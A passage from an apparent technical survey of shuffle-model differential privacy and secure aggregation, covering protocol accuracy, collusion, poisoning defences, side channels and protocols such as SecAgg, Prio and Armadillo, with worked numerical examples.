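This accuracy comes with weaker privacy for each individual report, as the second column of the table shows. At ε₀ = 12.1, a phone reports the wrong bit about once in 186,000 times, so anyone who can link a report to its sender can be almost certain of the true answer. In a large system, nearly all the protection comes from the shuffler and the other users.

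### One message or several

So far each phone has sent one message. If each phone sends several, the shuffler mixes all the messages, so the analyst can't tell which ones came from the same phone. This makes more accurate protocols possible. The table shows how the errors grow, leaving out constants. The last row gives the largest error on any word when each person contributes one word from a dictionary of d words.

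| Task | Local | Shuffled, one message | Shuffled, several messages | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting yes answers | √n/ε | √(log(1/δ))/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Adding numbers between 0 and 1 | √n/ε | n^(1/6) at fixed ε and δ | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Counting each of d words | √(n·log d)/ε | about n^(1/4) at fixed ε, for large d | log(1/δ)/ε² | no growth with n or d |

For yes-or-no counts, extra messages improve accuracy little, because one message per user already comes close to central accuracy. The protocol in *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) brings the error as close as desired to that of central Laplace noise, and the average number of messages per user approaches one as n grows. With 10,000 phones, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, roughly one phone in fifty would send an extra message, again ignoring constants.

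Letting each user send several messages also makes δ = 0 possible. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2024) describe a protocol that does this with an error of order 1/ε and uses about (log n)/ε messages per user. Earlier protocols either needed a number of messages proportional to n² to reach the same error or had a larger error, of order 1/ε^1.5.

Numbers between 0 and 1 are harder for single-message protocols, and they matter for training models because an update is a list of such numbers once the phone has rescaled it. In Balle and colleagues' protocol, each phone rounds its number to one of k + 1 evenly spaced levels, then sends either that level or a random one. More levels reduce the rounding error, but the blanket then has to cover more possible reports, so more phones must send noise. The best k is proportional to n^(1/3), which gives a squared error proportional to n^(1/3).

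By their formula, a million phones at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ would use about 16 levels and get a standard deviation of about 57, compared with roughly 1,000 in the local model and 1.4 in the central model. Balle and colleagues also proved that no single-message protocol can do better than n^(1/3). An accurate report has to lie close to the user's number, which lets the analyst rule out numbers that are far away.

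Cheu and colleagues avoided the compromise by turning each number into many bits. A phone that holds 0.3 makes a long list of bits, about 30 percent of them 1s, then randomizes the bits and sends each one as a message. The error is nearly as low as in the central model, but with n phones, each phone sends about ε√n messages, or 1,000 for a million phones at ε = 1.

Cheu's survey of the shuffle model explains how later protocols need only a few messages per phone. Each phone adds a tiny amount of noise to its number, chosen so that the total noise has the distribution that a trusted server would use. It then splits the noisy number into random pieces that add up to it, with sums wrapping around at some large value like the hours on a clock. The analyst can add up all the shuffled pieces but can't tell which ones belong together, and so learns almost nothing except the noisy total. The error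 is of order 1/ε, and each phone sends about 1 + log(1/δ)/log(n) messages, or two to three in the example with a million phones.

*Private Summation in the Multi-Message Shuffle Model* (2020) notes that some of these designs don't need a shuffler that handles several messages from one phone. The privacy analysis of the protocol with many bits also holds if each phone sends one message to each of several parallel shufflers.

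The burden of sending extra messages is clearest when counting words. In Balcer and Cheu's protocol, each phone sends two bits for every word in the dictionary, one recording whether its user typed the word and another that is nearly always 1. If nobody typed a word, the n phones send at most n ones for it, so the analyst can output exactly 0 whenever the total is n or less. Only words that somebody typed get a noisy count, so the largest error doesn't grow with the size of the dictionary. But each bit is a separate message, so a dictionary of 10,000 words requires 20,000 messages from every phone.

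In a later protocol by Cheu and Zhilyaev, also described in the survey, each phone sends randomized reports for itself and occasionally for invented users who typed nothing. With a million phones and the same dictionary, each phone sends well under two messages on average, ignoring constants. The error grows with the size of the dictionary, but only logarithmically.

These gains in accuracy can come with weaker protection if the shuffler fails. Cheu and colleagues proved that a single-message protocol always leaves some local privacy, with a local budget of at most ε + ln n. Multi-message protocols have no such limit. In Balcer and Cheu's protocol, the first bit each user sends is their true value, so users have no protection without the shuffler.

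### What stays out of reach

Sums and counts are enough for many purposes, including training by gradient descent, but some tasks remain much harder than in the central model. One is selection, which means finding the most popular of d options when each person may like any number of them. The number of users needed grows only as log d in the central model, but Cheu and colleagues proved that it grows at least as d^(1/17) in single-message shuffled protocols. The gap is exponential in theory, but the bound implies little in practice because d^(1/17) is only about 2 for a million options.

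The gap can be larger for protocols that must stay private even if half the users drop out. Suppose the company wants to know how many different words people typed, out of d possible ones. Cheu's survey gives an error of at least order √d/ε for such protocols, against 1/ε in the central model. For 10,000 words at ε = 1, that is around 100 instead of 1. The proof turns the shuffled protocol into a program that processes people's data one person at a time and protects their privacy even if someone seizes the computer halfway through and reads its memory. Researchers already knew that such programs can't count distinct items accurately, so the shuffled protocol can't either.

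Wei, Singh and colleagues (2026) state this limit more generally in *Balanced Additive Randomized Encodings for Shuffle Differential Privacy*. When privacy must hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power, the shuffled protocols that come close to the accuracy of the central model cover only statistical tasks such as summation.

A second round of messages removes this limit in theory. Cheu's survey describes a result by Beimel and colleagues in which users first agree on secret keys through the shuffler and then jointly run any central algorithm. The result assumes that most users are honest and that the rest follow the protocol. The protocol also loses much of the simplicity that made the shuffler attractive, because the phones now have to carry out a general secure computation.

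### Use in practice and research since 2025

Apple and Google relied on amplification by shuffling for the analytics in their Exposure Notification system, which warned people about contact with someone who had Covid-19. Feldman and colleagues point out that such a system doesn't have to release the shuffled list. Releasing only a result that could be computed from the list, such as the sum of the noisy reports, gives at least the same protection.

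Bittau and colleagues tested Prochlo on two software-monitoring tasks, a recommendation task and a deep-learning task, and reported useful results with strong privacy in all four. But most published deployments still rely on a trusted server. The blog post *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* uses the central model as its default and marks only the entries that differ.

Much recent work tries to calculate the benefit of shuffling more exactly, since a tighter bound lets phones add less noise for the same privacy guarantee. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) uses the blanket and clone arguments to compute better bounds numerically, because an exact calculation is too complex for most randomizers. Takagi and Liew (2026) argue that ε₀ is the wrong quantity to start from. Two randomizers with the same ε₀ can benefit very differently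 from shuffling, and normally distributed noise, which is common in model training, has no finite ε₀. They found that for large n the benefit depends mainly on a single number for each randomizer, which they call its shuffle index.

A randomizer that is optimal in the local model may no longer be the best choice once a shuffler is available. *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (2026) studies how to average lists of numbers, such as model updates, when each user sends one message. It uses the shuffle index to derive a lower bound on the error and constructs a randomizer that matches this bound for small ε and large n. A company that adds a shuffler to an existing local system should therefore reconsider both how the phones add noise and how much they add.

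## What happens when users or the shuffler collude

The privacy that a shuffler adds depends on the shuffler not telling the analyst who sent which report, and on most of the other users not telling the analyst what they sent.

### When the shuffler works with the analyst

If the shuffler reveals who sent each report, users are protected only by the noise their own phones added. In single-message protocols, this protection weakens as the number of users grows, because each phone adds less noise. Suppose one person in 100 typed the new word, and the analyst learns that a particular phone reported a 1. In the system with 10,000 phones, where the local budget ε₀ is 3.5, the probability that its owner typed the word rises from 1 percent to 25 percent. With a million phones (ε₀ = 7.7) it rises to 96 percent, and with 100 million (ε₀ = 12.1) to 99.9 percent.

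Some multi-message protocols, such as Balcer and Cheu's, leave no local guarantee. The same is true of a newer protocol that needs almost one message per user, according to Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2025), in *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy*. A design described by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Single-message Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocol for Accurate Distribution Estimation*, shows why. Each phone sends its true value along with several random ones. If the analyst learns which messages came from one phone, they can rule out every value not in those messages, so no finite ε describes the protection. With two random values per phone, at most three candidates remain. Cheu and Zhilyaev's protocol does keep a finite local budget, because it randomizes every message.

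### When users work with the analyst

The analyst can also collude with users, or break into their accounts, to learn what they sent and remove their reports from the shuffled list. Murakami and colleagues proved that the remaining users have the same guarantee as in a system with n reduced by the number of colluders. If everyone but one person colludes, that person is protected only by the noise their own phone adds.

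Murakami and colleagues report that ε rises from 1 to 7.2 when 10 percent of about 600,000 users collude, with δ = 10⁻¹². Their follow-up paper, *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data*, reports a rise from 1.1 to 8.3 when 100,000 of a million users collude. Both increases are much larger than the loss of 10 percent of the users should cause. Since ε is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of users, that loss should raise ε by only about 5 percent.

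These jumps come from a condition in the amplification theorem. The follow-up paper uses a newer version of the theorem, which applies only if ε₀ is at most ln(n/(8·ln(2/δ)) − 1):

1. With a million users the limit is 8.39. Phones with ε₀ = 8.3 meet the condition, and the theorem gives ε = 1.1.
2. With 900,000 users the limit is 8.29, so the same phones just miss it. The theorem then guarantees only the local budget, which is 8.3.
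3. Using the formula anyway, without the condition, gives ε = 1.12.

The jump therefore comes from a failure of the proof, not a measured loss of privacy. For yes-or-no randomized response with these settings, a direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives an ε of about 0.48 before collusion and 0.51 after. The figure of 7.2 also seems to come from the proof. It is the largest ε₀ that the older version of the theorem allows for that number of users, and removing a tenth of them lowers the limit to 7.1.

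Designers can avoid the problem by setting ε₀ lower to leave a margin for collusion. If the million phones used ε₀ = 8.2, the theorem would still give an ε of about 1.1 after 10 percent of users colluded, and the count would have only 5 percent more noise. To withstand collusion by half the users, ε₀ would have to be about 7.69, and the count would have 36 percent more noise.

A large enough coalition destroys the protection. If 900,000 of the million users colluded at ε₀ = 8.3, only about 25 of the remaining 100,000 phones would send a false bit. The probability that none did would be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is more than δ allows, so amplification would disappear. Murakami and colleagues also object that nobody knows how many users are colluding, so nobody knows the true ε. A margin can't fully answer this objection.

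Users can also weaken other people's privacy by withholding their share of the noise. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* that if half the users do this, the protection falls by half. The usual remedy is for honest users to double their noise in advance, which reduces accuracy even if nobody cheats.

### False reports behind a shuffler

Dong, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doppio* that shuffling can make poisoning less or more harmful. Phones add less noise when their reports are shuffled, so the analyst doesn't have to scale up the reports as much. A false 1 counts as 1.6 users in the local model at ε = 1, but as only 1.03 users in the shuffled system with ε₀ = 3.5. But the analyst can no longer trace suspicious reports to their senders.

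This anonymity matters most when each phone may send several messages. In one counting protocol, an attacker can add a number of false messages proportional to n, and the analyst can't distinguish them from the noise that honest users add. Dong and colleagues simulated a simpler version of this attack with 10,000 users, in which each malicious user submitted up to ten false records. Shuffled protocols resisted poisoning better than local ones when each attacker sent one record, but this advantage shrank quickly as each attacker sent more.

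Attackers can also exploit protocols that accept a yes or no for every item. Murakami and colleagues give an approximate formula for how much attackers gain by promoting chosen items in a shuffled version of RAPPOR. If 10 percent of users are fake and promote ten of the 915 items in the census data, with δ = 10⁻¹², the estimated shares of those items rise by a combined 106 percentage points at ε = 1 and 155 points at ε = 0.1. Such impossible totals are easy to notice, and discarding estimates too small to distinguish from noise greatly reduced the gain in experiments. Two defences developed for the local model brought no further improvement.

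One way to detect an attack is to fix the number of messages per user and check the total. This can show that somebody cheated, but it doesn't recover the correct answer. Wang and colleagues also want to recover a usable result, and propose the following procedure:

1. The users form a binary tree. Each leaf is one user, each higher node contains all the users below it, and the root contains everyone.
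2. The users in each node run the shuffled protocol separately, so with a million users each phone takes part in about 21 runs.
3. The analyst compares each node's result with the sum of the results from the two nodes below it. A large difference marks the node's result as poisoned.
4. The analyst replaces a poisoned result with the sum from the nodes below, going further down the tree if necessary.

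An attacker belongs to only one node at each level, so most of the tree remains usable. For yes-or-no counts, each phone sends on the order of log n messages instead of about one. The error stays of the same order as before if nobody attacks, and grows to order k(log n)³ with k attackers. These rates omit constants, but (ln n)³ is about 2,600 for a million users, compared with a standard deviation of 960 in the local model at ε = 1. The defence may therefore be worth using only in very large systems, or where attacks are rare enough that the error without attackers matters most.

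The shuffler could also authenticate users and limit how many messages each can send. Wang and colleagues reject this as unrealistic and of limited use. It is hard if the shuffler is an anonymous network, but a shuffler that sees its senders, as Google's Prochlo does, could at least limit each phone to one message.

### Moving the noise to the shuffler

The attacks above work because phones are responsible for adding noise, and dishonest users can skip it or reveal it. In an augmented shuffle protocol, the shuffler adds the noise instead, still without being able to read the reports. Murakami and colleagues describe these steps:

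1. Each phone encrypts its true value with the analyst's public key and sends it to the shuffler.
2. The shuffler keeps each encrypted value with probability β and discards the rest.
3. For each possible item, the shuffler draws a random number and adds that many dummy values. It can encrypt them because the key is public.
4. The shuffler permutes all the encrypted values and forwards them.
5. The analyst decrypts the values and counts each item. It subtracts the average number of dummies per item and divides by β.

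In the paper's example, five users hold the items 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2. The shuffler happens to keep 1, 1 and 3, then adds two dummies for item 1 and one each for items 2 and 3. The analyst receives the seven values in random order and counts four 1s, one 2 and two 3s.

A randomly ordered list contains no more information than the number of times each item appears. Each count is the number of real values the shuffler kept for that item plus the number of dummies. If β = 1, the analyst therefore sees the true histogram with independent random noise in each bin, as if a trusted server had added the noise. Changing one person's value lowers one bin by 1 and raises another by 1, so the noise in each bin must satisfy differential privacy with half the total budget.

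Colluding users no longer raise ε. They can help the analyst subtract their own values from the histogram, but they don't know how many dummies the shuffler added, so the honest users' counts keep all their noise no matter how many others collude.

False reports also no longer count for more than honest ones, because the shuffler treats a fake user's value like any other. If a share λ of the users is fake, they can raise the estimated share of their chosen items by at most λ(1 − f), where f is the items' true share. This is no more than they could achieve by lying in the central model. With 5 percent fake users and an item held by 1 percent, the increase is at most about 5 percentage points at any ε, compared with about 16 at ε = 1 in the local protocol that Cao and colleagues attacked.

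### What the augmented shuffler gains

Accuracy depends on how the shuffler draws the number of dummies. Since this number can't be negative, the most accurate version uses a distribution that peaks well above zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², with β = 1, the shuffler adds an average of 108 dummies per item, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The analyst subtracts the average, so only the variation around it causes error. A trusted server that protects a whole histogram in the same way, with Laplace noise, has nearly the same error.

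Murakami and colleagues compared their protocols with seven earlier shuffle protocols on four datasets, including a sample of the 1940 US census and check-ins at restaurants, gyms and other places in Manhattan. The most accurate version had a squared error 100 to 10,000 times lower, so typical errors were 10 to 100 times smaller. On the census data at ε = 1, the earlier protocols failed to estimate the frequencies of unpopular items. The new protocol estimated all but the two rarest of the 915 items, which only six and two people had.

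Discarding some of the real values reduces the number of messages and the noise needed from the dummies, though it adds sampling error. At ε = 1, a shuffler that keeps only 39 percent of the values can use a distribution that starts at zero and needs no δ.

The dummies require a lot of communication and computing when there are many possible items. A dictionary of 10,000 words takes about 1.1 million dummies, which is manageable, but the follow-up paper estimates that a billion items would take about 100 terabits of communication and three years of computing. Its alternative first counts short hashes of the values to find items that might be popular, then accurately counts only those items. Several layers of encryption allow the analyst and the shuffler to do this without contacting the phones again. This reduces the communication to 260 gigabits and the computing time to about a day.

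### A shuffler that must do more

If an augmented shuffler tells the analyst who sent each encrypted value, the analyst can decrypt the values and learn every user's true answer. Smaller failures also break the privacy guarantee. If the shuffler skips the dummies, a user who reports an age of 115 stands out even in a shuffled list. If it does everything else correctly but reveals how many dummies it added, the analyst can recover the exact histogram when β = 1.

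Li and colleagues consider this too risky and prefer a shuffler that only permutes messages. In their single-message protocol for numerical data, each phone sends a random number, with numbers close to the true value more likely, and the analyst smooths the reports to estimate the overall distribution. They tested it with 5 percent of users compromised and ε at or below 0.04. Attacks on the earlier protocols were almost as effective as they could be, while the new protocol scored more than three times as high on the team's own measure of robustness.

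The remaining local noise protects people from a dishonest shuffler and analyst only in fairly small systems. With 100 million phones, moving the noise to the shuffler loses very little of this protection. The case against augmentation is therefore strongest for small groups. In large systems, preventing the shuffler from colluding matters much more than preserving the local noise.

### Splitting the shuffler among several parties

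Dividing the shuffler's work can prevent this, so that no single organization can reveal the senders. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Utility and Security of the Shuffler-based Differential Privacy*, describe a way to do this with secret sharing. Each phone splits its value into random pieces that add up to it and sends one piece to each server. In every round, just over half of the servers receive the others' pieces, shuffle them in an order only they know, and distribute new pieces to all the servers.

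The servers repeat this for every possible choice of the group that permutes. Any coalition of fewer than half the servers misses at least one permutation, so it can't work out the final order. The number of rounds grows quickly, from 3 with three servers to 10 with five and 35 with seven. The paper's own protocol also uses cryptography to stop the shufflers from adding arbitrary false reports, which could bias the result.

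Dong and colleagues combine a divided shuffler with noise added on the servers, and do most of the work in advance:

1. An assisting server agrees on a random mask with each phone. It also prepares a permutation and the noise, and splits both into shares for two computing servers.
2. Each phone subtracts the mask from its value and sends the result to both computing servers.
3. The computing servers permute the values and add the noise using only their own shares, without exchanging messages during this step.
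4. The analyst adds the two servers' results to get a shuffled list of noisy values.

For 10,000 users with 64-bit values, steps 3 and 4 took 0.42 seconds. For 100,000 users, they took 13 seconds with 64-bit values and 168 seconds with 1,024-bit values. A tenfold increase in users multiplied the time by 31 to 46. Splitting each computing server's work between two machines cut the time by more than half. The preparation requires extra communication, but the servers can do it while they wait for users to submit data.

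The system assumes that all the servers follow the protocol and that none of them collude. The assisting server knows every mask and each computing server holds every masked value, so if the assisting server colludes with either computing server, the two can recover all the raw data. Dong and colleagues propose a larger version in which each computing server becomes a group of m servers, which they say raises the number that must collude from two to m + 1. The current system also requires users to register in advance and works only with batches of a fixed size.

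### Cheaper shuffles that leak a little

Cryptographic shuffling requires fewer resources if the shuffle is allowed to reveal a limited amount about the order of the messages. In a differentially oblivious shuffle, swapping the messages of two honest users changes the probability of anything an attacker sees by at most a factor of e^ε₁, plus a small slack δ₁. An observer may learn something about who sent which message, but this differential privacy guarantee limits how much.

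Zhou and Shi (2022), in *The Power of the Differentially Oblivious Shuffle in Distributed Privacy Mechanisms*, proved that the leak from an imperfect shuffle adds to the privacy budget. If a perfect shuffle would give ε = 1 and the imperfect one leaks ε₁ = 0.1, the total is 1.1. The amplification still depends on the number of honest users, so n must exclude colluders here too.

The shuffle's leak can count more than once if phones send several messages. In Zhou and Shi's protocol for adding numbers, m messages per phone add m·ε₁ to the privacy budget. But m grows extremely slowly with the number of users, and their formula gives two messages per phone for both a million and 100 million users. Some of these shuffles can also reuse one secret permutation for repeated data collection, which keeps the shuffle's leak from accumulating over time, though the privacy loss from the phones' own reports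 still does.

### What network traffic reveals

Even a perfect shuffler can't hide that a phone has sent a message. *Side-Channel Attacks and New Principles in the Shuffle Model of Differential Privacy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who observe the timing, number and length of a user's messages. Someone monitoring a wireless network can often infer these, and a curious shuffler sees them directly, although it can't read the encrypted contents.

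Timing can reveal which batch a report belongs to, so shuffling conceals it only among the other reports in that batch. Suppose a phone uses ε₀ = 7.7, chosen for shuffling with a million other reports, but timing places its report in a batch of 1,000. By the argument of Feldman and colleagues, the batch contains on average fewer than one "clone" of the target's report, so shuffling gives almost no protection. Message length can narrow the group further. In the numerical examples of Wang and colleagues, attacks using timing and length increased the privacy loss by 200 to 4,100 percent and could reveal a user's secret value with a probability above 90 percent.

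The number of messages can be even more revealing, because in some multi-message protocols it depends on the user's data. An observer who counts the messages can then rule out some values with certainty, which makes ε infinite.

Phones can hide the length by padding every message to the same size. To hide the timing, the analyst can run independent queries at the same time, and phones can send dummy messages in rounds where they have nothing to report. Padding and dummy messages both use more bandwidth. Wang and colleagues found that in protocols where the number of messages depends on the user's value, some standard uses of dummy messages still leave an infinite privacy loss. Such protocols need to encode the data differently, so that the number of messages no longer depends on that value.

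## Secure aggregation and servers that do not collude

A shuffler removes the names from users' reports but still passes on every report. For a count or an average, the company needs only the total. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of users' reports, so nobody sees an individual report in readable form. It still requires some trust, because privacy fails in some designs if enough phones help the server, and in others if two servers combine their data.

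### Masks that cancel out

In the classic design, every pair of phones agrees on a random number called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 9, and all sums wrap around at 100, so 117 becomes 17. A and B agree on the mask 62, A and C on 17, and B and C on 88.

1. A adds both of its masks and sends 3 + 62 + 17 = 82.
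2. B subtracts the mask it shares with A, adds the one it shares with C, and sends 5 − 62 + 88 = 31.
3. C subtracts both of its masks. The result, 9 − 17 − 88 = −96, wraps around to 4.
4. The server adds 82 + 31 + 4 = 117, which wraps around to 17, the true total.

The server learns nothing from 82 alone, because the masks could have been any numbers. If B colludes with the server, they can remove the mask 62, but the mask 17 still hides A's value. The server can work out what A sent only if B and C both collude with it.

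A model update may contain a million numbers, and each needs its own mask. In SecAgg, the protocol Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of phones agrees on a short secret key, and both use a pseudorandom generator to expand it into the same long list of masks (described in *DisAgg*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026). The phones must also round their updates to whole numbers in a fixed range. Mehmood and colleagues found that this rounding does negligible harm to the model if the range has at least 2³² values.

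### When a phone drops out

Suppose C's battery dies after the phones have agreed on their masks. The server receives 82 + 31 = 113, which wraps around to 13, but A's and B's values add up to only 8. The extra 5 comes from the masks that C's message would have cancelled, since 17 + 88 = 105, which wraps around to 5.

To let the server remove such leftovers, each phone divides its secret keys among the other phones in advance, using Shamir's secret sharing. For example, C can share the secret 7 by choosing a random slope, say 4, and giving each phone a point on the line 7 + 4x. One phone gets 11 (at x = 1) and another gets 15 (at x = 2). Any two points determine the line, and the secret is the line's height at x = 0. In wrap-around arithmetic, a single point is compatible with every possible secret. If C uses a curve of degree d instead of a line, recovering the secret takes d + 1 points.

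A dishonest server could exploit this recovery step by receiving C's message, claiming that C had dropped out, and using the recovered masks to uncover C's value. To prevent this, SecAgg has each phone add a second mask of its own and share the key to that mask too. The other phones then reveal the keys to a phone's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or the key to its own mask if it didn't, but never both.

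SecAgg requires a lot of coordination. With 1,000 phones there are 499,500 pairs, and the number of messages the server must handle grows as the square of the number of phones. SecAgg+, a 2020 version, links each phone to on the order of log n others, where n is the number of phones, but phones still have to stay online for several rounds. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, report that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, and that the need for phones to stay online has limited its wider use.

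Newer protocols such as *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) and *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) need only one message from most phones, with the help of a small committee. In OPA, each phone sends its masked update to the server and pieces of its key to a committee of other phones. Each committee member adds up the pieces it receives, and the server uses these sums to remove the combined mask from the total of the masked updates.

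In DisAgg, the committee adds up shares of the updates themselves, which avoids the masks and much of the cryptography. In simulations with 100,000 phones and updates of 100,000 numbers, it was 4.6 times as fast as OPA. But Mehmood and colleagues calculate that with a million phones and a million parameters, each committee member would have to download 12 gigabytes per round, compared with 32 megabytes in OPA. A larger committee would reduce this to 269 megabytes, and DisAgg would still be three times as fast as OPA.

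### Splitting each value between two servers

Phones need no masks or committee if there are two servers that don't collude. Each phone splits its value into two random shares that add up to it, and sends one to each server. With the same three phones:

| Phone | Value | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 71 | 32 |
| B | 5 | 18 | 87 |
| C | 9 | 40 | 69 |
| Total, wrapped at 100 | 17 | 29 | 88 |

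Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The two totals, 29 and 88, add up to 117, which wraps around to 17. Neither server learns anything about any phone's value from its own column. If a phone drops out before sending its shares, the servers leave it out of the count and have no masks to repair.

A malicious phone could split 50 into shares when its value should be 0 or 1, and neither server would detect it. Prio, a system Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, prevents this by having each phone attach a proof that its value is in the permitted range. The servers check the proof together without learning the value. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies a faster version called Prio3.

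*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. It proposes an internet standard, DAP, which was still a draft in October 2026. It gives the example of a height survey that accepts values from 80 to 250 centimetres. A malicious phone can falsely report 250 but can't report 400. In a yes-or-no count, a false report therefore counts as at most one user, unlike in the local model.

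A two-server system protects privacy even if only one server is honest, but both must be honest for the result to be accurate. Barnes and colleagues warn that either server can change the total without detection by altering its share.

### How much noise collusion costs

Exact totals can expose individuals, so somebody still has to add noise. If the server adds it, the server sees the exact total first. To avoid this, each phone can add a small part of the noise, as in some shuffled protocols, before it masks or splits its value.

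Some of the phones may tell the attacker what noise they added. *On the Round Complexity of the Shuffle Model*, by Beimel, Haitner and colleagues, covers this case by defining privacy against coalitions of t parties, whereas the local model assumes that everyone else colludes. Suppose there are n phones, a fraction c of them may collude, and the total needs noise with variance σ².

1. If each phone adds independent noise with variance σ²/n, the variances add up to σ².
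2. The colluders reveal their noise and the attacker subtracts it. Only (1 − c)σ² remains, which is too little.
3. Each phone therefore adds noise with variance σ²/((1 − c)n) instead. The (1 − c)n honest phones now contribute exactly σ² between them.
4. The published total contains the noise from all n phones, which has variance σ²/(1 − c).

This works directly for normally distributed noise, because normal variables add up to a normal variable. Laplace noise can also come from many small independent parts, if the phones draw them from a suitable distribution. With Laplace noise, 10,000 phones and ε = 1, the keyboard company's count would have these errors:

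| Share of phones that may collude | Total variance | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|
| None | σ² | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.11σ² | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2σ² | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10σ² | 4.5 |
| 99% | 100σ² | 14 |
| All but one | 10,000σ² | 141 |

The last row is the local model, where randomized response reduces the error to 96. Nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from assuming that all but one of the phones collude. Protecting against collusion by half the phones adds 0.6 to the standard deviation, while going from 99 percent to all but one adds 127.

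Underestimating c weakens privacy gradually. If the designer allows for 50 percent of phones colluding but 75 percent do, the honest phones supply only half the required variance. With normal noise and δ = 10⁻⁶, that raises ε from 1 to about 1.4. Phones that drop out before sending anything add no noise, so the designer should count them in c too. Allowing for 10 percent dropouts and 10 percent colluders gives a total variance of 1.25σ².

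Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, consider avoiding this extra noise by having the parties generate a single noise value by secure computation, so that none of them knows any part of it. This is slow with the usual methods. In a test with two parties on a simulated long-distance network, one Laplace value took about 19 seconds and one Gaussian value about 61 seconds.

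Fu and Wang also found that many such systems leak data. The systems first draw a standard noise value, rounded to a fixed grid, then multiply it by a publicly known scale. If the scale is 2, the noise is always an even number of grid steps, so anyone who sees the published result can tell whether the true result was odd or even, and can therefore distinguish two datasets whose results differ by one step. An attack using this leak succeeded almost every time against two published systems, Orchard and DP-BREM+. Fu and Wang's replacement prevents the leak and runs 190 to 1,317 times faster than the insecure method.

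### Several servers, at least one of them honest

The servers can also add the noise, if each adds enough to protect users on its own. Steinke (2020), in *Multi-Central Differential Privacy*, studies this arrangement with m servers. The attacker may control all but one server and all but one user. Everything the attacker sees, including the honest server's published output, must be differentially private with respect to the remaining user's data. The guarantee assumes an attacker with limited computing power, because the messages to the servers rely on encryption.

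Each server adds noise with variance σ² to its total, so the result has variance mσ². The formula for phones gives the same variance when m − 1 of the m servers are dishonest, since c is then (m − 1)/m. With one server this is the central model, and with as many servers as users it is as accurate as the local model. In the keyboard example, two servers would give a standard deviation of 2.0 and ten would give 4.5, regardless of how many users collude.

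Steinke also describes a way to find the most popular of many options, which is hard for shuffled protocols. Each server adds noise to its share of each option's total. The servers then run a small secure computation that reveals only which option has the highest noisy total. Steinke expected this to be practical but did not test it.

The DAP draft suggests that each of its two servers add its own noise, which protects users even if one of them is malicious. Prio3 also works with more than two servers. More servers protect privacy better, but they add noise, and each is another party that could corrupt the result.

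### What it costs to withstand cheating

So far we have assumed that the server follows the protocol. Security against a malicious server or malicious clients requires extra messages and proofs. The following table gives figures from several protocols. Only the figures for Armadillo and ACORN-robust can be compared directly, because the others come from different tests.

| Protocol | Cheating it protects against | Rounds | Cost |
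|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg (2017) | None by the server | 4 | Messages grow as n² |
| SecAgg (2017), extended | Malicious server | 5 | One more round, for signatures |
| DisAgg (2026) | None by the server | 3 | 4.6 times as fast as OPA with 100,000 clients |
| ACORN-robust (2023) | Malicious clients | 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients | Baseline for Armadillo |
| Armadillo (2025) | Malicious clients | 3 | 1.6 times the client computation of ACORN-robust, less on the server |
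| WillowFold (2026) | Server that adds up incorrectly | One message from most clients | Proof under 60 kilobytes for 8 million clients |

The server must wait for slow phones in every round, so *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reduces the number of rounds by aggregating in two layers. The phones encrypt their updates, and the server adds up the encrypted versions. A second aggregation then recovers the sum of the keys, which are much shorter than the updates. Each phone proves that it did its arithmetic correctly, and the server checks each proof in a few milliseconds.

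Armadillo computed a sum up to 8.9 times faster than ACORN-robust. It takes three rounds, the same number as Flamingo, a 2023 protocol without protection against disruption. Withstanding malicious clients therefore no longer has to add rounds, although the proofs still require extra computation. The tests of Armadillo assumed that at most 5 percent of clients were malicious and at most 5 percent dropped out.

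A malicious server could attack SecAgg by giving different phones different lists of dropouts. It could then collect both kinds of key for the same phone and uncover that phone's value. To prevent this, the extended version adds a round in which the phones sign the list and check one another's signatures. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies similar checks to training on recordings of brain activity. The server must commit to a fixed list of the clients' public keys, and each client checks its neighbours' keys against that list. But the protocol assumes that registration was honest, so its checks would not detect fake clients on the list.

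A protocol can also require the server to prove that it added up the inputs correctly. In Willow, the committee checks this, and the committee's work grows in proportion to the number of clients. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) replaced this check with a short proof that takes less than a second to verify for 8 million clients, an improvement of about 100,000 times over Willow. They also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof.

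Other recent protocols reduce the same burdens. IACR (2025), the association of cryptology researchers, announced TACITA, in which the server can't manipulate the clients' encrypted messages and each client sends the same amount of data however many others take part. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) needs two rounds. With 1,024 clients, its server sends the committee less than 1/100 as much data as in Flamingo or Willow, and the committee sends back less than 1/300 as much.

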